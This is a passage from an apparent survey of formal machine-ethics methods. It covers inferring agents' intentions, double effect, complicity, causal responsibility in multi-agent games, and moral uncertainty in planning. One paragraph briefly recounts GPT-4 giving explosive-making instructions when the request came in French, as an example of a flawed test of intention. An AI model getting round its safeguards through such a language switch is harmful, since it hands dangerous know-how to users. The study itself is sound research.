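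The program derives the agent's intention from an obligation. If an agent believes it is in a certain situation, believes it ought to do something in that situation, and in fact ought to do it, the program concludes that the agent intends to do it. In the test cases, the modeller states that the agent ought to save two people on the track, and the program infers that the agent intends them to survive. The modeller therefore still supplies the intention, but indirectly, by stating the obligation. The rule also cannot derive the intention of the bystander who wants to kill an enemy, because he has no obligation to kill. Unless the modeller adds that intention by hand, the bystander's action satisfies F3, because the program cannot prove a bad intention.

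In *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) acknowledge another gap in the logic. Its rule linking intentions to later perceptions leaves out agents who fail to do what they intend.

To check F4, the program deletes every formula that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it. In the switch case, the two people on the main track are still saved after the person on the side track is deleted. The push fails the test because nothing stops the trolley once the person on the bridge is deleted. The program reached both verdicts in about four seconds.

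| Step | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the model | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating no action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F1 and F3, both cases together | 0.57 s | (included) |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s (passes) | 0.055 s (fails) |

These times are a poor guide to larger problems, because no program can settle every question in a logic this expressive. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) sketches an algorithm for automating some of the proofs.

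Deleting the whole person prevents the modeller from separating the onlooker's death from the impact, but it gives strange results in other cases. Deleting the fat man from the cave also unblocks the exit, so his death would count as a side effect of the escape. The test is too strict when the harm and the benefit involve the same person. If a drug cures a patient but causes nausea, deleting the patient also deletes the cure, so the nausea would count as a means and F4 would forbid the treatment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their definition is imperfect and becomes unintuitive when the two effects share objects.

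They also argue that a checker needs access to a system's intentions. Suppose two self-driving cars have the same utility function and each must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine of double effect. They say utility alone doesn't determine what an agent intends, since winning a million dollars has high utility, but most rational people know it is out of reach and so don't intend to win it.

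### Working out intention from preferences

We may learn more about what an agent intends from its utilities if we also consider what it believes its actions can change. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. They represent the agent's beliefs as probabilities over causal models and assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

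This simple version fails when an agent has two sufficient reasons. The bystander with an enemy would throw the switch to save the five even if the enemy were safe, and would throw it to kill the enemy even if the five were safe. The simple test implies that this bystander intends neither result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore consider sets of outcomes. An agent that does `a` intends to affect everything in a set `O` if:

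1. `EU(a) ≤ EU(a', with O fixed as a would leave it)` for some alternative `a'`, where `EU` is expected utility.
2. No smaller part of `O` meets the first condition.

`O` is a smallest set of results such that, if the agent could get them without doing `a`, it would no longer have a reason to prefer `a`. To intend a particular result, the agent must also consider it possible and the best of the possible results for the variables concerned.

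The table applies this to two bystanders in the trolley problem. The first assigns −1 to each death. The second also assigns −1 to each of the five deaths, but assigns +2 to the enemy's death.

| What stays fixed if the bystander refrains | Value for the first bystander | Value for the second bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | −5 |
| The one person dies | −6 | −3 |
| The five live | 0 | 0 |
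| The one dies and the five live | −1 | +2 |
| *For comparison: throwing the switch* | −1 | +2 |

For the first bystander, guaranteeing that the five live is enough to make refraining at least as good as throwing the switch. Guaranteeing the death as well would also be enough, but the definition counts only the smallest sufficient set of outcomes as intended, so the first bystander intends to save the five but does not intend the death. For the second bystander, neither guarantee is enough alone, so both outcomes are intended. The definition distinguishes the two bystanders without a list of their intentions, but it needs accurate utilities.

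Whether an effect counts as intended depends on how the modeller divides events into variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a version of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back towards the five people, and hitting the person on it stops the trolley. If the model has separate variables for the impact and the death, the agent who pulls the lever intends to hit the person but not to kill them. If one variable covers both, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using one variable when the agent cannot imagine hitting the person without killing them.

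*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) addresses the related problem in logic of how an agent can intend an act without intending everything it brings about. Its model includes both the worlds in which the agent's intention succeeds and the decision the agent is trying to make, but someone still has to specify how the agent sees that decision.

What an agent counts as intending also depends on which alternatives its action is compared with. Suppose someone can save George, or can save both Tom and Jim but lose a new pair of shoes. Each life is worth 10 to this agent, the shoes are worth 10.5 and any rescue takes 1 unit of effort. Saving George is worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so the agent saves George. If the only alternative considered is doing nothing, the agent intends only to save George. If saving Tom and Jim is also considered, the agent also intends to spare the shoes.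 Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend including the options that society regards as moral, which makes their account of intention depend partly on a moral judgement.

### Intention in an MDP or POMDP

A POMDP policy prescribes actions but contains no reasons for them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest adding goal states and splitting a POMDP's states into separate variables so that a program can distinguish good effects from bad ones. The modeller would then supply the intention, as in HERA.

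The rewards might serve as desires instead. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a legal definition under which people intend an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about and act because of that belief. An agent rewarded for an outcome could be said to want it. But a *model-free* agent, which learns which actions lead to reward without learning how its environment works, may not have the kind of belief the definition requires. A program that plans with a POMDP at least has a model of its actions' effects.

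Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, extend Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition from single actions to policies, using causal models that can represent MDPs. They also correct a fault in it. Suppose an algorithm recommends videos and earns a reward when the user keeps watching. Its best result is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot influence whether this happens. The 2018 definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only in that case. The corrected version holds an outcome fixed only in the circumstances where that is needed to remove the agent's reason for its policy. The algorithm then intends to keep the user watching when the user is awake, and intends nothing about the case where the user is asleep.

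This approach works on the trolley MDP with a switch that jams one time in ten. Throwing the switch is worth −1.4. If the five were going to survive in the same nine cases out of ten anyway, waiting would be worth −0.5, which is better than throwing the switch, so the agent intends to save them. If the one person were going to die in those nine cases anyway, waiting would be worth −5.9, which is still worse than throwing the switch, so the agent does not intend the death.

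Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, don't use rewards at all. They compare the probability `P` that a policy leads to an event with the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy under consideration could achieve:

`intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)`

A quotient near 1 is evidence that the agent was trying to bring about the event, provided that the gap between `P_max` and `P_min`, called the *scope of agency*, is large enough. In the case study, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, which was too low for a conclusion. Across 21 scenarios that varied the road, the view and the pedestrian's caution, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, which counted as evidence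 of an intention to hit the pedestrian. Two other driving policies had final quotients of 0.53 and 0.14.

The quotient cannot separate a means or an aim from a side effect. In the trolley MDP, the probability of the one person's death is 0.9 if the agent throws the switch and 0 if it waits, so the death has a quotient of 1 and a scope of 0.9. Saving the five has the same figures. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which uses the same measure, warns that high values at a single state can have other explanations. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) measures intention as the probability that an agent will reach and fulfil a given desire, so it would also give the death a high score if an analyst listed the death as a possible desire.

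### Stipulated or inferred?

A stipulated intention is reliable when it helps to produce the behaviour. A planning program searches for actions that achieve its stated goal, so the goal helps explain why the program chose its plan. Cano Córdoba and colleagues make the same point about agents whose code contains explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. HERA's lists are weaker evidence because they play no part in choosing the action. A false entry would change the moral verdict without affecting anything else in the model.

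Learned policies usually contain no goal that an inspector can read directly. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that one could ask such a system what it intends, but would then have to trust the answer. Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which the tester guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course.

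The test matches their definition exactly only if the agent responds optimally to every change and never switches policy without gaining by it. It can fail badly for other systems. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the danger. To test an intention properly, an investigator has to guarantee the outcome without changing anything else that the system responds to.

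Behaviour also reflects what an agent believes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites proofs that mistakes in an agent's model of the world limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its actions. It therefore assesses behaviour against both the agent's internal beliefs and the facts. This matters for double effect because a bystander who wrongly thinks the side track is empty cannot intend the death there.

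When a policy's rewards are known, Ward and colleagues' definition is the most useful of these methods because it separates aims from side effects without requiring a list of intentions. The rewards may still differ from the designer's purpose. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the same definition to the design, so an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. An investigator would then need evidence about why the developers built the system that way.

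## How does each formalism represent what other agents do?

The event calculus of Berreby and colleagues distinguishes John, who enables a harm by telling Pat where Sam is, from Pat, who causes it. It can do this because every action and omission names its agent, as in `act(john,tell)`, and a causal chain stops wherever someone makes a choice. HERA's models and Abel and colleagues' POMDPs have only one decision maker and represent everyone else as part of the background.

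### Enabling another person's wrong

Enabling another agent's action can earn praise as well as blame. Berreby and colleagues give the examples of donating to a charity that hands out medical supplies and knowingly giving a cocktail to an alcoholic. The program also covers cases where the other agent does nothing, since whatever makes an action possible also enables its omission. If the charity never hands out the supplies, its culpability increases, but the donor's goodwill remains.

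Legal philosophers disagree about whether an accomplice causes the crime. One view is that someone who merely enables another person to cause an evil has not caused that evil. Berreby and colleagues attribute this view to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and to Moore (2007), in *Causing, Aiding, and the Superfluity of Accomplice Liability*. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and causality*, argues that nobody can take part in another's wrong without contributing to it causally.

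The program follows the first view by default, because enabling is not transitive. One extra rule switches it to Gardner's view (leaving out the label for the simulation):

`r(causes,E,T1,U) :- r(enables,E,T1,I), r(causes,I,T2,U), event(E), auto(U), T1<T2.`

If event E enables a choice I, and that choice later causes an automatic event U, then E causes U. If Pat's attack causes an injury, John's tip now causes the injury as well.

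Neither setting closely matches the views of the philosophers associated with it. According to *Do We Need a Doctrine of Complicity?* (2016), Moore claims that criminal law could drop the doctrine of complicity, because a properly interpreted concept of causation would cover every accomplice who deserves to be held responsible. That claim is hard to reconcile with a rule that enablers never cause the harm. In *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, Gardner argues that accomplices make different types of causal contribution, whereas the extra rule treats John's tip and Pat's attack as having the same relation to the injury.

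Taken literally, the rule also applies to people whom nobody would call accomplices. Suppose a donation enables the charity to hand out medicine, but the charity doesn't, and patients die. The donation enables the omission and the omission causes the deaths, so the rule makes the donation a cause of the deaths. Restricting the rule to enabled actions would fix this case, but a bus driver who took Pat across town would still be a cause of Sam's injury if Pat had no other way to get there, because the rule has no condition about what the enabler knew or wanted.

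The program also misses some obvious accomplices. Nothing in the model influences what an agent chooses, so a mob boss who orders a murder neither causes nor enables it. The modeller could make the order a precondition of the killing, but this would imply that the killer could not have acted without it, which is usually false.

### Models with one decision maker

In HERA, the options belong to one agent, so other people's behaviour has to be written into the equations. Mr Smith presumably decides for himself whether to exercise, but the equation `exercises := motivated` has the same form as the one that makes an overloaded boat sink. A model of John's tip might contain `attack := tip` and `injury := attack`. The tip is then a but-for cause of the injury, just as it would be if John had switched on a dangerous machine. This is close to Gardner's view, but a modeller can adopt it without deciding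 to. The program could not switch to the other view because the model doesn't record that the attack was someone's choice.

A POMDP represents what other people do in its transition probabilities and what they want in its hidden state, as it does for the person in the Burning Room. Suppose Pat attacks Sam 30% of the time after learning where Sam is, and an injury has a reward of −10. Telling Pat where Sam is then has an expected reward of −3. Sending Sam across a bridge with a 30% chance of collapsing and injuring Sam would have the same expected reward.

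This is good enough for choosing an action as long as Pat's behaviour stays the same. If Pat came to expect tips and planned around them, the fixed probabilities would be wrong unless the state recorded that history. The model also can't be used to assign blame to Pat, because Pat has no actions in it.

### Agents that judge each other

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, object that most work on ethical agents considers only an agent's own decisions, although the agent will have to interact with others. In their model, an agent uses one procedure to judge both its own options and other agents' behaviour. Cointe (2016), in *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management*, divides the procedure into four processes:

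1. *Awareness* produces the agent's beliefs about the situation and its desires.
2. *Evaluation* determines which actions are possible and which are desirable.
3. *Goodness* uses values and moral rules to determine which actions are moral.
4. *Rightness* applies a list of ethical principles, in order of preference, to find the right action.

One of Cointe's sample principles counts an action as right if it is possible, not immoral and desired.

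To judge another agent, the agent runs the procedure on that agent's situation and checks whether the behaviour it saw was right. It may know only what the other agent did, or it may also know some or all of the beliefs, values and rules behind the behaviour. It has to use its own beliefs, values and rules in place of any it doesn't know.

Cointe and colleagues applied the model to agents that trade financial assets according to their stakeholders' moral preferences. Suppose one trader sees another buy shares in a weapons maker. The purchase is immoral by the first trader's rules, but the buyer may have different rules or may not know what the company makes. The judgement therefore depends on whose rules and beliefs the procedure uses. In the later paper *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent uses its judgements to form an "image" of how ethically the others behave,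 which guides cooperation. Nallur reports that getting several autonomous agents to agree on even one norm is hard, so such agents may well keep judging each other by different standards.

To determine how much an agent contributed to a harm that several agents produced together, a model needs to represent how each agent's choices affect the others'. Knowing that the agent acted wrongly is not enough to determine its contribution.

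### Dec-POMDPs and information states

A *decentralized* POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, has several agents, each acting on its own observations. The next state depends on all their actions together. Triantafyllou and colleagues give each agent an *information state*, which contains whatever the agent bases its next decision on, such as its past actions and observations. They then turn the Dec-POMDP into a structural causal model, as Buesing and colleagues did with the POMDP. Agent `i`'s action at time `t` becomes

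`A_{i,t} = g(I_{i,t}, U_{i,t})`

where `I_{i,t}` is its information state and `U_{i,t}` is noise. If a program changes one agent's action and replays the rest, the other agents may observe something different and react to it.

These reactions complicate definitions of actual cause. In one of the paper's examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will do so at each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

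If the first poisoning were removed, the assassin would use the second chance and the victim would still die, so an intervention has to block both poisonings. Under the but-for test, which here allows a set of actions to be a cause, the cause of death was therefore poisoning the water at the first chance and *not* poisoning it at the second.

Triantafyllou and colleagues find this counter-intuitive and propose a property called *counterfactual eligibility* to exclude it. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information state in the counterfactual case. When the second chance came, the assassin knew the water was poisoned. In the counterfactual case the water would have been clean, so the second action is not eligible.

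Halpern's 2015 definition already gives a better answer here because it can hold the second action fixed as it actually was, which leaves the first poisoning as the only cause. It has more difficulty with an example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into either the victim's water or wine, and the assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

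Under Halpern's definition, poisoning the wine and putting the antidote in the water are both causes of the victim's death. The second counts because the victim would live if the poison stayed in the wine and the bodyguard put the antidote there too. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

To exclude this result, Triantafyllou and colleagues require *actual cause-witness minimality*. Halpern's definition already excludes unnecessary actions from the cause, and the new property extends this requirement to the actions that the test holds fixed. Poisoning the wine is a cause on its own, so the test can't hold it fixed to blame the bodyguard. Adding a theory of what is normal doesn't solve the problem, because if worlds where the poison and the antidote end up in the same drink count as abnormal, the extended definition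 identifies no cause of death.

Their own definition starts with a smallest set of actions whose replacement would have prevented the outcome, and divides that set in two. The actions whose information states stay the same are the cause. The others are the *contingency*, which must be set in a certain way for the cause to make a difference.

| Definition | Assassin with two chances | Bodyguard and assassin |
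|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Poisoning at the first chance and not poisoning at the second | Poisoning the wine |
| Halpern, 2015 | Poisoning at the first chance | Poisoning the wine; also, separately, putting the antidote in the water |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues | Poisoning at the first chance | Poisoning the wine |

The new definition does less well on the puzzle that opens the paper, a version of *bogus prevention*. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. The assassin doesn't want to kill anyone and adds poison only because the antidote is there. Halpern's definition counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival because the victim would have died if the coffee had contained the poison but not the antidote, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote.

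Triantafyllou and colleagues fault Halpern's definition for counting the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, but their own definition does the same. Changing either action alone leaves the victim alive, so the smallest set of changes that leads to the victim's death contains both. The assassin would have had different information without the antidote, so the poisoning is the contingency and the antidote is the cause. Both definitions need a theory of normality to avoid this result.

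The new definition can also fail to handle preemption. In the pollution case, Halpern's definition identifies the speaker factory as the cause by holding fixed the fact that the medicine waste did not cut off the supply. Triantafyllou and colleagues allow only actions to be held fixed, so saving the water requires stopping both factories. The result then depends on what the medicine factory knew, which should not affect whose waste did the damage. If the medicine factory couldn't tell whether the speaker factory was running, the two factories' actions are jointly the cause. If it could tell, stopping the speaker factory would have changed its information state, and the speaker factory's action is the only cause.

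### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to turn causes into *degrees of responsibility* in 2004. As Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt it, an agent's degree is

`m / k`

where `k` is the number of actions in the cause and its contingency together, and `m` is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. If there are several causes, the agent gets the highest value. When the two factories start at the same moment, the cause contains one action by each, so each has a degree of 1/2. An agent that could have changed the outcome with one action has a degree of 1. The degrees don't have to add up to 1.

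The formula has the awkward result that an assassin who is more determined to kill is less responsible. An assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of responsibility of 1. One who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because the second attempt adds an action to the contingency.

Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting an agent's own actions in the contingency towards `k`, so both assassins have a degree of 1. They also replace the highest value with a weighted average over all the causes, reasoning that an agent involved in many causes had more power over the outcome than an agent involved in one.

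### Who lost the card game?

The definitions were tested on Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. Each player starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, the top card of a shuffled deck becomes the prize and is worth its number in points. The players each bid one card at the same time, and the highest bid wins the prize.

In the experiment, two teams of two competed, and the team with the higher combined bid won the prize. One agent tried to match its bid to the value of the prize. Its partner bid its highest card for valuable prizes and its lowest card for the rest. The opponents chose partly at random, and the model treated them as part of the environment, much as a POMDP treats all agents but one.

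Triantafyllou and colleagues examined which of the two agents' actions had caused their team not to win. They analysed 50 games for each N from 4 to 8, considering at most four actions at a time, and used Gumbel-max models to determine what would have happened if the agents had acted differently.

The outcome of even a simple game can have many causes. In a five-round example, all four players match every prize and the game ends 0–0. Under the new definition, this outcome has 19 combinations of a cause, its replacement and a contingency. The first agent could have won by opening with a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5, so its Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility is 1. Its partner could also have won by opening differently, but only if one later action had also changed, so the partner's degree is 1/2.

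With six cards each, the two agents take 12 actions in a game. In most of these games, Halpern's definition counted at least two actions as parts of causes even though they failed counterfactual eligibility, and the but-for test counted at least three. Most games had at least 13 actual causes, and at least four of them failed minimality under Halpern's definition.

Correcting for these failures changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on how responsibility was calculated. These figures come from the most affected game, so they don't show the typical effect. The original Chockler–Halpern method was the most sensitive to failures of eligibility, but correcting for minimality changed its results in only one of the 250 games.

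The experiment shows that the choice of definition can greatly change who gets the blame, even in a game not designed as a philosophical puzzle. It can't show that the older definitions are wrong, because Triantafyllou and colleagues chose the two properties themselves. The argument for those properties depends on the poisoning examples.

The search for causes soon requires a lot of computation. Twelve actions yield 793 sets of one to four actions, and the program must try different replacement cards for each set. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible changes and concentrates on the branches that look most promising. The method also uses the structure of the definitions of cause and responsibility to discard some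 branches. In tests on Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, it almost always approximated the agents' degrees of responsibility better than random or brute-force search.

The 2022 experiment also assumed that the investigator knew all the noise in the model, which is rarely true. The 2023 method samples noise values that fit what happened and averages the resulting degrees. Sometimes so many possibilities fit the record that even unlimited computing power would not produce a good estimate.

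### Responsibility in concurrent games

Recent research often uses *concurrent games*, in which all agents choose their moves at the same time and their combined moves determine the next state. These models can represent what a group could have achieved as well as what it did. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) connects concurrent games to structural causal models.

*Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) adds simultaneous moves to the situation calculus. Each time step is a single action, `tick(m1, ..., mn)`, with one move for each agent. A cause is a smallest group of moves that would still have produced the outcome if the other moves had been replaced with `wait`. Earlier situation-calculus definitions could not represent two factories starting at the same moment.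 Under this one, each factory's production is a separate cause, because either would have been enough to produce the outcome.

The main example has two killers, a waiter and a guard. Each killer adds half of a lethal dose to a drink, and the waiter serves it. The guard could have intervened but does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, the second killer would have served it one step later. The outcome to explain is the attempted murder.

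A group is *causally responsible* if all its members made moves that belong to the same complete causal chain. It is *passively responsible* if it could have prevented the outcome while everyone else kept to their strategies. *Combined responsibility* requires both.

| Group | Causally responsible | Passively responsible | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No | No |
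| The guard | No | Yes | No |

The guard is not causally responsible because doing nothing is never a cause in this framework, whereas an omission can be a cause under Berreby and colleagues' rules. The waiter is not passively responsible because the second killer had a backup plan.

Karimian and colleagues say that this result fits the waiter's role as an innocent bystander. But every agent in these games can see the current state and all past moves, so the waiter could see that the drink was poisoned when she served it. She is cleared because someone else would have served it, the same excuse that Berreby and colleagues reject when a mob member offers it. Without the second killer's backup plan, the waiter would have had combined responsibility, however innocent she was.

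Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate degrees of responsibility in games that involve chance. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and will crash unless at least one of them stops. Neither brakes. If they had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop 20% of the time, and car 2 would have failed 60% of the time.

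| Which cars brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Car 2 only | 0.6 |
| Car 1 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.12 |

Mu and Najib divide responsibility using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It averages the difference each agent makes over every order in which the agents could join the group. For car 1, not braking raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if car 2 brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it doesn't. The average increase is 0.64. For car 2, the increases are from 0.12 to 0.2 and from 0.6 to 1, which average 0.24. The two degrees of responsibility add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk of a crash when both cars brake.

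Car 1 is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. By the same calculation, a car whose brakes never worked would have a degree of responsibility of 0. That may be fair to a driver who could not have known about the brakes, but an owner who neglected them would also get 0 unless the game includes the earlier decision about maintenance. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

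The analysis also covers agents that care about their share of responsibility as well as their reward. In the example, each car wants to save time, but caring about responsibility would give it a reason to brake besides avoiding the damage of a crash. Finding a stable set of strategies for such agents takes at most a polynomial amount of memory for the kinds of goals considered.

Researchers are starting to test such methods on systems of AI agents. *AUDITA* (2026) assigns degrees of responsibility for failures, including those of a group of language-model agents that solve mathematics problems together. A second test uses a deterministic simulation of a facility with several robots, so the researchers can change an action, rerun the simulation and calculate the correct degrees exactly. They can then measure an attribution method's error, but the "correct" degrees depend on the chosen definition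 of responsibility.

Most of these definitions apply only after something has gone wrong. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, point out that people can also deserve blame for creating a danger, for example by leaving a gun where a child can reach it. They describe a medical adviser choosing between treatments under which the patient's risk of death is 55%, 30% or 10%. Because no treatment is certain to save the patient, a definition that requires a sure way to prevent the harm would never hold the adviser responsible, even for choosing the treatment with a 55% risk.

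Under one of Gladyshev and colleagues' alternatives, an agent is responsible if it doesn't choose the safest option. This seems right for the adviser but too strict for a self-driving car that has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed and could reduce the risk to zero by stopping in a car park. They therefore also define responsibility for increasing a risk. The car would be responsible in this sense if it sped up and raised the risk to 0.005%, but not if it continued at its current speed.

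Their framework can also represent what agents know. Someone who doesn't know the password to a safe does not count as having a way to open it, even though entering the right password would work. With a condition like this, a model could clear a waiter who didn't know the drink was poisoned, whether or not a killer was ready to serve it instead.

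## What happens when outcomes or moral theories are uncertain?

A doctor faces *outcome uncertainty* when she doesn't know whether a drug will work. Better evidence about the drug would reduce this uncertainty. She faces *moral uncertainty* when she doesn't know whether it is right to deceive a patient into taking the drug, and the moral uncertainty would remain even if she knew exactly what the drug would do.

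The basic event calculus of Berreby and colleagues has little ability to handle uncertainty about outcomes or moral theories. It is deterministic and has no way to combine the verdicts of different moral principles when they disagree. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021) regard chance as an unsolved problem for logic-based systems in general.

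Abel and colleagues' POMDP can represent uncertainty about both outcomes and moral theories, because the correct ethical utility function is part of its hidden state. But the agent averages over the candidate functions, so the modeller has to put them all on one scale.

### Uncertainty about values in HERA

For the HERA robot that learns from praise and punishment, the results of each action are certain, but whether those results are good is uncertain. The robot represents this uncertainty with a set of causal agency models, each with a probability. Lindner and colleagues call this set a *doxastic* causal agency model. In their version of Cake or Death, baking a cake is worth +1 or −1 and killing three people is worth +3 or −3, so the set contains four models.

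The robot assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and the reverse for criticism. It sees someone praise a cake and then someone criticise a killing.

| Model | Probability at the start | After the praise | After the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bad, deaths bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Cakes good, deaths bad | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
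| Cakes bad, deaths good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Cakes good, deaths good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The robot's *belief in permissibility* for an action is the total probability of the models in which a given principle permits it.

| Principle | Action | At the start | After the praise | After the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Bake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Utilitarian | Kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
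| Double effect | Bake | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Double effect | Kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pareto | Bake | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pareto | Kill | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The praise makes no difference under the utilitarian principle. If deaths were good, killing would be worth more than baking even if cakes were good too, so the verdict depends only on the value of deaths. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether human utilitarians also find the praise uninformative.

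The measure ignores how much is at stake. A belief of 0.2 that killing is permissible would be the same for three deaths as for three million. Lindner and colleagues also don't say how confident the robot must be before it acts, or what it should do when the principles give different figures.

### Judging a choice from its possible futures

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) deals with uncertain outcomes and conflicting moral theories together. Its *Multi-Moral MDP* keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP but replaces the single reward function with several *moral considerations*. Each consideration assigns a "worth" to what happens, which can be a utility or a record of whether the agent broke a rule. A *weak ranking* orders the moral theories by priority and allows ties.

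The program chooses between plans using *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who took the apple could later regret passing up a good chance of something far better, but someone who tossed the coin and lost could reply that it had been a good bet. Only the apple leads to justified regret, so the procedure selects the coin toss.

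The 2023 program turns this into a contest between arguments. Every possible outcome of an action supplies an argument that the action was acceptable. An argument from outcome X attacks one from outcome Y of a different action if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did Y break a moral principle that X did not? For utilitarianism, did X have higher utility?
2. Was Y's action more likely to break that principle? For utilitarianism, did X's action have at least as high an expected utility?

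The second question protects an agent who chose well but was unlucky. If every action has some outcome open to attack, the program chooses the action for which such outcomes have the lowest total probability. The 2025 paper calls this total the action's *non-acceptability*.

### The lost insulin

The case study in the 2025 paper asks whether an agent should steal insulin for someone who needs it. If the agent waits two hours instead, the person has a 0.84 chance of dying. A death has a utility of −10, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Stealing has an expected utility of −5. A utilitarian would therefore steal, while a deontologist with a rule against theft would wait.

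The table shows the results of applying the attack questions to these figures. When one theory ranks above the other, only attacks from the higher-ranked theory count.

| Ranking | Non-acceptability of stealing | Non-acceptability of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism higher | 0 | 0.84 | Steal |
| Deontology higher | 1 | 0 | Wait |
| Equal | 1 | 0.84 | Wait |

When the deontological and utilitarian theories are ranked equally, every outcome of stealing is open to a deontological attack, because stealing always breaks the rule and waiting never does. Waiting is open to a utilitarian attack only if the person dies.

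This is a weak reason to wait. The program adds up the probabilities of the outcomes open to attack without considering how bad they are, so the agent will risk any harm that is less than certain rather than take an action that is certain to break a rule. If the chance of survival fell to 1%, the non-acceptability of waiting would rise only to 0.99 and the agent would still wait. It would also wait if a million people needed the insulin.

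The result can also change with the details of the model. In the larger version that Kolker and colleagues used for their experiment, stealing is the preferred option when the moral theories have equal rank, with a non-acceptability of 0.237.

That version has 286 combinations of state and time. The program, which uses a heuristic search that concentrates on promising plans, solved it in 52 to 77 milliseconds, depending on the theories and their ranking. It is hard to predict from one small problem how the running time would grow on larger ones.

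The method assumes that worth is *additive*, meaning that a history's worth is the sum of the worths of its steps. This works well for counting deaths or broken rules, but less well for fairness, which can depend on the combination of steps, as with the robot that must side once with Ann and once with Ben.

### Moral limits on a policy

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep the agent's task separate from its ethics. The rewards in their MDP describe only the task, such as driving across a city quickly. A *moral principle* `ρ` then divides policies into moral and immoral ones, and the program solves

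`maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)`

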